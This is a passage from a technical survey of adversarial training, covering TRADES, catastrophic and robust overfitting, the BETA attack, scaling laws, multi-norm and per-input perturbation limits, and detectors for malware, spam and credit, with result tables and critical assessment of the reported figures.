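| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The robustness gained per point of clean accuracy lost falls quickly. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robustness by 18, while going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robustness by only one.

On a larger network, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With β = 1, TRADES scored higher on both, at 88.64% and 49.14%, so its advantage did not come only from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

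The second term does not use the label, so TRADES is easy to extend to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinarily trained model to predict labels for these images, and trains the robust model to match those predictions with and without an attack.

Other methods take the reference prediction from a helper network. In *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a small guide network learns from unaltered images while the main network learns to reproduce the guide's outputs on attacked ones. An additional loss pulls the guide towards the main network's outputs under attack. This lowers the guide's accuracy on unaltered images, which helped the main network up to a point. A guide that becomes accurate too quickly seems to set targets that the main network cannot match.

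### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Replacing the attack's ten steps with one speeds up training, because the attack takes most of the training time, but it can leave the network vulnerable to PGD. In the table for Mądry and colleagues' network, the version trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, a higher share than for unaltered images, but none of the PGD examples.

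Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, saw the same pattern develop during training. The robust accuracy of their FGSM-trained ResNet-18 under Auto-PGD (APGD) fell from 41.56% at its best checkpoint to 0.00% at the end of training, while its accuracy under FGSM stayed at 94%.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. FGSM tests only the corner of the permitted box that the gradient at x points to. The network can therefore lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that this corner is harmless, and the single step then misses the corners that still cause misclassification. One remedy is to run PGD periodically on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy falls.

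Starting the single step from a random point can delay collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start postponed collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent collapse at larger limits, and attributed its benefit to shorter perturbations rather than more varied training examples. A full FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. A random start reduces the average length by up to 42%, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. In the same paper's tests, plain FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for training with ten PGD steps.

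*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start helps the network recover after it has begun to collapse. To support this, it reports an experiment that used no random starts but followed each collapse with a few batches of PGD training. Robust accuracy fell and recovered several times, and the network ended up robust. Single-step training with random starts but no PGD batches collapsed after around 15,000 batches. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns how often collapse begins and the other concerns whether the network recovers.

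Later remedies mostly try to keep the single step informative, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at the original and perturbed inputs, which keeps the loss close to linear. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and leaves out the projection. Other methods learn where to start the step or reuse information from earlier passes through the data.

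### Robust overfitting and the choice of inner loss

Training with many PGD steps avoids the collapse, but robust accuracy can still decline gradually. When Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten-step PGD examples, robust accuracy on test images jumped after they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and the usual remedy is to keep the best checkpoint instead of the last.

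Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss. Training is meant to reduce errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so both the attacker and the defender use cross-entropy instead. This works for the defender because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, and lowering it far enough forces the error down. But an attacker can raise an upper bound without causing any errors, which is why attacks on cross-entropy miss some adversarial examples that attacks on the margin find.

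Their solution gives the two sides different objectives, hence "non-zero-sum". The attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class over the true one, and the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class j, start a separate perturbation δ_j.
2. Raise f_j(x + δ_j) − f_y(x + δ_j) with any standard optimiser, projecting onto the budget and the valid range after each step.
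3. Keep the perturbation with the largest lead.

If the exact maximum is positive, the perturbation makes the model misclassify the input; otherwise, no perturbation within the budget can make a wrong class score higher than the correct one. Training then updates the weights as usual, using the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation.

The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified examples.

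| Training method and attack steps | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA nearly eliminates the decline from the best checkpoint to the last. The methods perform similarly at their best checkpoints, where BETA's main advantage at ten steps is its clean accuracy. TRADES beats PGD training by a point under ten-step PGD, but loses this lead when the evaluation includes the stronger attacks.

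BETA also needs more computation per step. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA need 90 gradients per image, compared with ten for PGD. Robey and colleagues did not show what PGD training would achieve with the same computation, so some of the benefit may come from a more thorough attack rather than from the change of loss.

They write that using cross-entropy for both the attacker and the defender removes all guarantees, but the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues described still holds whenever training brings the true worst-case loss below log 2. The mismatch matters when that loss stays high, as it does on many CIFAR-10 images. With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so there is no mismatch. BETA therefore has the same inner problem as ordinary adversarial training when the model is a detector of malware, spam or fraud.

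BETA also works well as a test. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of the full AutoAttack ensemble. Targeted APGD, a component of AutoAttack, did as well or slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps.

### More data and larger networks

Robust overfitting suggests that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are too few, and the largest recent gains have come from adding millions of images made by generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the quality of the synthetic images. They fitted the formula

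loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where the loss is the TRADES loss under attack and β is a fitted exponent. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is what remains with unlimited amounts of both. Poorer images raise both B and E, so more of them cannot fully make up for low quality.

With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same computing budget as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. The best model, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Another model, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

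Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Scaling up without adversarial training helps against a different kind of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on corrupted, masked and restyled images, with no limit on the size of the change. The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects. None of the attacks used the model's gradients, so the results do not show how these models would fare against PGD.

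### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The prediction extrapolates roughly nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, so the precise level is uncertain.

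They found a plausible reason for a ceiling when they examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images. They judged 727 invalid, either because no object was recognisable or because the attack had made the image look like another class. An attack on a robust network has to change what the picture seems to show, and a limit of 8/255 sometimes allows this at a resolution of 32 × 32 pixels.

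If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement is less striking because the same people also misclassified some of the 2,629 images before any attack, so the perturbations account for only part of the shortfall. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Preliminary tests suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images, in which case the network is learning some wrong labels.

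### The leaderboard and the price in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It is another WideResNet-94-16, modified with MeanSparse. The survey's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so progress on this benchmark has slowed since synthetic data brought rapid gains.

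Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up this figure for 184 of the 186 models on the leaderboard. For about half of them, no figure existed for the same network, so he used the figure for a closely related one. The table gives averages over all models in each category, and the last column uses exact matches only.

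| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

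The best models lose less accuracy than these averages. Bunzel uses a reference accuracy of 95.34% for WideResNet-70-16, a smaller relative of the top CIFAR-10 model. If that figure also applies to the larger network, the top model lost less than two percentage points. Its accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the most accurate classifier of any design.

These comparisons probably understate how much robust training reduces accuracy. Many of the strongest robust models were trained on millions of synthetic images, while the reference figures come largely from the papers that introduced each network and from public code for ordinary training. An ordinarily trained network might be more accurate than its reference if it were trained on the same extra images.

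### Why robustness to one norm does not carry over

Training at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most about 0.03, so it does not prepare a network for the larger changes to single values that ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits allow. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, and the usual ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1.

Linear models show that the norms can even favour opposite weights. The robustness radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, so ℓ∞ robustness requires a small sum of absolute weights, while ℓ1 robustness requires that no single weight be large. Here are three models that give an input the same margin of 1:

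| Weights | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.577 | 1.000 |
| (1.2, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.435 | 0.698 | 0.833 |

The first model is the most robust under ℓ∞ and the least robust under the other two norms. ℓ∞ training would favour it.

Mądry and colleagues found a similar specialisation inside their digit classifier, trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each set pixels below a threshold to zero. A dark pixel brightened by 0.3 stays below the threshold, so the change has no effect. An ℓ2 limit of 4.5, however, lets an attacker turn 20 pixels from black to white. The network seemed fairly robust to PGD at that limit, but the gradient is zero below a threshold, so PGD may have missed adversarial examples.

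The same narrowness appears with perturbations that no norm describes. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images overlaid with geometric masks, and the networks learned to cope with masks in new shapes but not in new colours. Liang and colleagues suspect that adversarial training protects only against the patterns of perturbation it has produced. Different norms, losses and solvers produce different patterns, so a network might be vulnerable even to a different attack under the same norm.

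The direct remedy is to train against several norms at once, as in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). The permitted region becomes the union of an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 ball, and the inner problem is to find the worst perturbation in that union. A simple method is to run one attack per norm and train on the perturbation with the highest loss, which roughly triples the computation needed for the attack.

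Suppose the linear models have to withstand an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 and an ℓ1 limit of 0.8. The first model fails under ℓ1 and the second under ℓ∞. The third passes both, but its margin under each norm is smaller than that of the model specialised for that norm. Multi-norm training is meant to produce this kind of compromise. It still covers only the norms included in training, and robust accuracy against their union cannot exceed that against the hardest norm alone.

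### Language models and perturbed embeddings

A word cannot change by a small amount, but a language model begins by turning each piece of text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and those numbers can. Developers can therefore apply the min-max problem to the embeddings:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(E(x) + δ, y; θ) ].

E(x) stands for the embeddings of a request, and y for the response that the developer wants, such as a refusal to help with something harmful. The inner problem needs only a few gradient steps, whereas a search over words would need many runs of the model. Training must also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, since otherwise a model could achieve a low worst-case loss by refusing everything. The small digit networks failed in a similar way when they gave every image the same label.

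The budget ε does not match the changes people can make to text. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any possible text, much as most changes to a list of malware features don't correspond to a working program. Replacing a single word can also move an embedding further than ε. A model that is robust within the ε-ball may therefore not be robust to rewording, so developers have to test the trained model on actual text.

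Zimmerli and colleagues summarise earlier research on language models and report that larger models are not consistently more robust. At a fixed model size, extra computation has so far helped attackers more than defenders. However, larger models gain more from defensive training, which might eventually give defenders the advantage.

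## Training on attacks under non-uniform limits

When limits differ between features, adversarial training alternates between attacks and weight updates as before, but it no longer penalises every weight equally.

In the linear example, the limits (0.45, 0.15, 0.15) allow an attack that lowers the margin from 1 to −0.125. This raises the logistic loss from 0.313 to 0.758, compared with 0.633 under a uniform limit of 0.25. For any weights w, the worst-case loss is

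log( 1 + exp( −margin + 0.45|w₁| + 0.15|w₂| + 0.15|w₃| ) ).

Training pulls each weight towards zero with a strength equal to its feature's limit times the probability of the wrong class on the attacked input, which is 0.531 here. The pull is 0.239 on the first weight and 0.080 on each of the others, compared with 0.117 on all three under the uniform limit. Training therefore shifts a model's reliance towards features that the attacker can hardly change.

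The next table shows why this is useful and risky. Models A and B both give the unaltered input a margin of 1, and the entries are the margins left after the best attack.

| Model and weights | Uniform limit of 0.25 | Limits 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 | Limits 0.15, 0.45, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.175 |
| B: (0.5, −2, 1) | 0.125 | 0.325 | −0.125 |

A uniform limit gives no reason to prefer either model. Training under the limits (0.45, 0.15, 0.15) favours B, but B, unlike A, fails if the attacker can change the second feature by 0.45.

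With a Mahalanobis limit, the penalty inside the exponential becomes ε√(wᵀΣw), which is ε times the standard deviation of the model's score across the data used to compute Σ. If those data are legitimate files, training adjusts the weights to keep each malicious file's score on the right side of the boundary even after the attacker shifts it by ε of those standard deviations. For two features with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty for weights of (1, 1) is three times that for (1, −1). Training thus favours contrasts between features that usually move together, such as a credit limit that is high relative to income.

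### Malware, credit and spam detectors

Erdemir and colleagues compared training under uniform limits with training under their importance-based and covariance-based limits on four detection tasks. For Windows malware, they also tested training with their mask. They always trained a four-layer network with ℓ2 PGD, perturbing 90% of the samples that an attacker would want to disguise. They matched the methods by the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations, or distortion.

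Non-uniform training did well on malicious PDFs altered by EvadeML, which can add, remove and swap objects in a file.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Altered PDFs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Uniform limit | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Covariance of legitimate files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

With covariance-based training, 7.1% of the altered PDFs escaped detection, compared with 12.6% with uniform training. Each method used the distortion limit that worked best for it, so a badly chosen uniform limit does not explain the gain. But the altered PDFs came with the dataset, so EvadeML had not searched for weaknesses in these particular detectors.

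For Windows malware, the test set was 9,000 altered programs. A greedy attack produced some of them by adding bytes until a chosen model's score fell below a threshold. The rest had an extra section filled with a constant or with text from a harmless file. Ordinary training detected 73% of them on average, and adversarial training gave these detection rates:

| Distortion in training | Uniform | Correlation with label | Covariance of legitimate files | Mask |
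|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| 6.7 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| 18 | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 95.8% |

Non-uniform training does better than uniform training in every row, but comparing the methods at equal distortion exaggerates its advantage. Covariance-based training leads uniform training by 2.7 points at a distortion of 6.7, yet uniform training at 11 does slightly better than covariance-based training at 6.7. Clean accuracy stayed between about 95% and 96% throughout, so a defender would lose little of it by training uniformly at the larger distortion. When each method is trained at its best distortion, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation that Erdemir and colleagues report between runs.

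The mask, which Erdemir and colleagues designed around these attacks, kept a clear lead of 5.6 points, but it did not help against every attack. In their supplement, 70.8 of every 1,000 programs padded with harmless text evaded the masked model at a distortion of 6.7, compared with 58.7 for the uniformly trained model. The ordinary model missed only 35 of every 1,000 programs padded with zeros, fewer than the uniformly trained or masked model missed at any distortion.

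The credit data are a weak test. Ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 69.7%, but 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would do as well. Against LowProFool, an attack that avoids changing important features, the largest lead for non-uniform training was 2.6 points, or about four of the 155 altered applications. The lead was 0.7 points, or about one application, when each method was at its best distortion.

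On Twitter spam, the attacker fitted a simple linear model around each account to decide which features to change. The model detected 17.5% of the altered accounts after ordinary training, at best 89.6% after uniform training, and at best 93.3% after non-uniform training with the covariance of all the data. But at a distortion of 0.7, non-uniform training with the covariance of only legitimate accounts gave 89.1%, half a point below uniform training.

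The leads were much larger when Erdemir and colleagues attacked the spam detectors with standard methods such as JSMA, which changes the most influential features a few at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that the models withstood.

| Distortion and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.5 | FGSM, ε = 1 | Carlini–Wagner | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, uniform | 91.6% | 24.1% | 20.2% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 39.3% |
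| 0.1, covariance | 91.9% | 28.7% | 27.1% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 51.7% |
| 1, uniform | 86.5% | 40.2% | 33.0% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| 1, covariance | 87.6% | 81.3% | 79.9% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| 1.5, uniform | 86.0% | 74.4% | 62.4% | 59.7% | 69.0% | 64.5% |
| 1.5, covariance | 87.0% | 94.5% | 91.0% | 73.0% | 86.4% | 98.4% |

Some of these figures are implausibly good. DeepFool failed on 98.4% of attempts even though it has no limit on perturbation size, and Pintor and colleagues list this kind of failure as a warning sign. Erdemir and colleagues ran DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA with a library's default settings, and stronger settings might narrow the gap or reverse it.

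### An attacker who knows Ω

None of these attacks used Ω. An attacker who knew it could exploit it in two ways.

One option is to search the region used in training more thoroughly. Erdemir and colleagues' steps did not match their limits, so the trained model may still be vulnerable to changes within the limit it was trained on. Testing this would require PGD with correctly scaled steps, which they did not run.

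The other is to make changes that Ω penalises heavily. They tested this indirectly by attacking the spam detectors with uniform ℓ2 PGD, which can move in any direction. They also tested "Combo" training, whose perturbations satisfy both the covariance limit and the uniform one. The next table shows the share of attacks the detectors withstood.

| Distortion in training | Attack limit | Uniform | Covariance | Combo |
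|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 30.5% | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90.2% | 93.3% | 91.4% |

The covariance-trained model shows no sign of a weakness here, but its advantage over uniform training is puzzling. Uniform training is meant to minimise the worst-case loss over exactly the region that uniform PGD searches. If both the attack and the training are exact, no other method should do better on the training data at the same limit. Covariance-based training might do better because it uses larger perturbations on some samples, since only the average size was matched. This cannot explain why Combo also did better than uniform training, because all of Combo's perturbations respect the uniform limit. Combo's advantage must therefore come from better generalisation to new accounts or from imperfect optimisation, and the experiments do not separate the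 two.

### A different limit for each input

Limits can also differ between training examples. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that a perturbation of 8/255 can make look like a deer. A network that classifies every image within that distance as a bird will misclassify some real deer. Other pictures still show the same object after much larger changes, so a single limit is too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

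Three methods set the limit ε_i for training example i in different ways:

| Method | Starting value | How ε_i changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive training | A uniform limit, usually for ten passes through the data | Rises by a fixed step if PGD fails at the larger limit, stays if PGD fails only at the current one, and otherwise falls by a step |
| Max-margin training | A small minimum | Becomes the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the prediction |
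| Customised training | Zero | Rises by a fixed step if PGD fails at the larger limit, and otherwise stays, up to a cap of 8/255 |

Instance-adaptive training needs its uniform warm-up because an untrained network makes random predictions, so PGD would succeed on almost every image and the limits would quickly shrink. The method also smooths each change in ε_i over successive passes, and trains on the unaltered version of any image the network already misclassifies.

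Balaji and colleagues mainly improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.20% to 87.26%, but its robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. A wide residual network improved on both measures, from 86.85% to 91.34% clean and from 44.84% to 46.54% robust, although its accuracy under transferred attacks fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. On CIFAR-100, the wide network gained 9.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.1 points of robust accuracy.

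Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, aimed instead to increase each input's robustness radius directly. They proved that lowering the loss at the smallest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the radius. Training at a fixed ε has this effect only when ε equals the radius. Training with a smaller ε raises a lower bound on the radius, while training with a larger one raises only an upper bound, so the radius may shrink.

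For example, suppose a one-dimensional input has margin 0.2 − t after a change of size t, so its radius is 0.2. At ε = 0.5 the margin is −0.3. A weight update that changes the margin to 0.1 − 0.6t raises the margin at ε to −0.2, which lowers the training loss. But the prediction now changes at t ≈ 0.167, so the input is easier to attack.

Ding and colleagues approximate the smallest perturbation by running PGD once and then searching along the direction it finds. They stop enlarging a radius once it reaches a chosen cap, and train on misclassified examples without altering them. They estimated the ℓ2 radii of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after uniform and max-margin training. Uniform training with a limit of 2.5 had in effect failed to make many difficult images robust, since 37.8% of the radii were below 0.05. After max-margin training with a cap of 3, only 20.4% were.

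The next table compares their ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks combined PGD from ten random starts with perturbations transferred from the other networks in the study.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
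| Max-margin, cap of 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

Max-margin training keeps most of the robustness to large perturbations that PGD training at 16/255 gives, without the loss of clean accuracy. It is also much less sensitive to its setting. PGD training at 24/255 failed, leaving the network at 10.90% clean accuracy, about the level of guessing, although raising the limit gradually over the first 50 passes prevented this. TRADES, which uses one limit for every image, did better than max-margin training up to 12/255 and only slightly worse above that. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), max-margin training did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. The method proposed in that paper sets limits with a preset formula instead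 of a search, and gives much larger limits to images that are already robust.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) reports the most striking results for per-input limits. Its customised method also softens the labels, reasoning that a model should be less certain about an input that has been perturbed more. At the cap of 8/255, the settings used spread 31% of the label's weight at random over all the classes. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way reached 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

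The second figure, 73.38%, is probably far too high. It would nearly match the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, which came four years later and used far more data. Under an attack on the score margin, robust accuracy fell to 61.88%, and Cheng and colleagues note that smoothed labels tend to help more against PGD than against margin attacks. Adding the margin to the training loss raised accuracy under the margin attack to 71.67%, but that attack is not an independent test of a model trained on the margin. The adaptive limits also do not explain the gain, because without smoothed labels they did not raise robust accuracy significantly above that of standard adversarial training.

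### Unequal protection between classes

An average over classes can hide the ones that adversarial training protects poorly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that differences between CIFAR-10 classes are negligible after ordinary training but large after adversarial training at 8/255. The best class, cars, had an error rate of 6.1% on unaltered images and 34.3% under attack. Adversarial training reduced errors under attack much less for cats and dogs, which were already hard to classify.

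*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) measured how many attack steps it takes to fool the network on images from each class. Classes that withstand more steps also tend to have higher robust accuracy. A rule that sets ε_i by whether PGD succeeds will therefore tend to give small limits to the classes with the lowest robust accuracy. That may help their clean accuracy, but it does not train the network to resist attacks on them at the full limit.

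Methods that try to help the worst class change either its limit or its weight in the loss. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures differences between classes without running attacks, describes examples of both. One early method reweights classes and adjusts their limits, and another adapts the strength of the attack to each class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) gives a general form for the weighted methods:

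minimise over θ the sum over classes k of w_k · R_k(θ),

where R_k is the average loss under attack for class k and w_k is its weight. Training on only the worst class is the extreme case.

Suppose one model has robust error rates of 20%, 40% and 60% on three equally common classes, and another has 30%, 45% and 50%. The averages are 40% and 41.7%, so the first model is better under uniform weights. With weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the weighted errors are 46.7% and 45%, so the second is better. Its error is ten points lower on the third class, but ten points higher on the first and five points higher on the second.

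Raising a weak class's limit is riskier than raising its weight. If many of its images already have radii below ε, a larger ε moves training further into the range where a lower loss need not mean a larger radius, according to Ding and colleagues' theorem. A larger weight leaves the limit unchanged but makes the network use more of its capacity for that class. Neither method removes genuine overlap between classes, as when a permitted change can make a cat look like a dog.

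### An attacker who prefers vulnerable inputs

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, kept ε the same for every input and changed how often the attacker picks each one. They give each attacked input a weight of

exp(−α · (probability of the true class − highest probability of a wrong class)).

The attacker picks inputs in proportion to these weights, so confident mistakes come up most often. With α = 2, an input the model gets wrong by 0.5 has weight 2.72, and one it gets right by 0.5 has weight 0.37. If these are the only two inputs, robust accuracy is 50% when the attacker picks evenly and 12% when they pick by weight.

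Training can use the same weights, multiplying each example's loss by its weight. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a limit of 0.031.

| Training | Inputs picked evenly | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.29% | 25.09% | 17.33% | 11.66% |
| PGD, reweighted | 49.53% | 26.49% | 18.92% | 13.19% |
| TRADES | 53.38% | 33.36% | 25.92% | 19.78% |
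| TRADES, reweighted | 54.10% | 36.36% | 29.52% | 23.62% |

Accuracy for TRADES falls from 53.38% to 19.78% because the attacker, using the same altered images, picks the misclassified ones on average about 4.6 times as often as the others. Reweighted training lowers that ratio to about 3.8 and raises accuracy to 23.62%, but the share of images that withstand the attack rises by only 0.72 points. Most of the recovery therefore comes from changes in the model's confidence. On handwritten digits, the recovery was larger, from 52.15% to 66.71%, even though the share of images that withstood the attack fell slightly.

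This makes the measure easy to inflate. Dividing all the model's scores by a large constant leaves every prediction the same but brings the probabilities close together. The weights then become nearly equal, and accuracy on the same altered images rises from 19.78% back towards 53.38%. An attacker who uses only the inputs that fool the model would be unaffected. The measure is more useful for comparing models with similar confidence than for estimating what a real attacker would achieve.

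### Attacks that ignore the training limits

As model B illustrated, a real attacker need not respect the limits used in training. This objection applies to every method that reduces some limits. The clearest test of limits that differ between inputs is on ImageNet, where Balaji and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with a uniform limit of 16/255 and another with adaptive limits. They then attacked both models using the same limit for every image, with the aim of producing a randomly chosen wrong label.

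| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Adaptive limits | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The objection holds only for large perturbations. Adaptive training is better up to 8/255, partly because it starts from a much higher clean accuracy, but at 16/255 it loses 13 points. Larger networks followed the same pattern.

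Giving an input a smaller limit may not reduce its protection, because uniform training may have failed to protect it anyway. Max-margin training left fewer CIFAR-10 images with tiny radii than uniform training did, even though it attacked the difficult images with smaller perturbations. A large uniform limit can also reduce robustness to weaker attacks. Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 at limits of 0.01 and 0.03, then attacked both at 0.01. Robust accuracy on test images was 69.79% for the first network and 66.04% for the second, although both classified more than 99% of the attacked training images correctly. Training slightly above the expected attack limit is less harmful. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) raised the training limit to 1.1 or 1.2 times the test limit of 8/255 and concluded that this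 tuning can slightly improve robustness.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested adversarial training with limits that differed between pixels. They set the limit to zero for important pixels, so that the network could keep using fine details there, and to 8/255 for the rest. On CIFAR-10, the important pixels were the smallest set that accounted for at least half of the total gradient of an adversarially trained network. During testing, AutoAttack could change every pixel.

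They compared this with PART, which does the opposite. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) describes PART as reducing the limit for pixels that rarely affect the result, so that the network focuses on the essential parts of the image.

| Network and training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34, uniform | 83.85% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
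| WideResNet-34, PART | 78.48% | 68.73% | 57.21% | 33.84% |
| WideResNet-34, important pixels fixed | 86.07% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |
| ResNet-18, uniform | 74.39% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, PART | 79.99% | 70.33% | 58.80% | 34.89% |
| ResNet-18, important pixels fixed | 82.34% | 72.40% | 60.15% | 35.10% |

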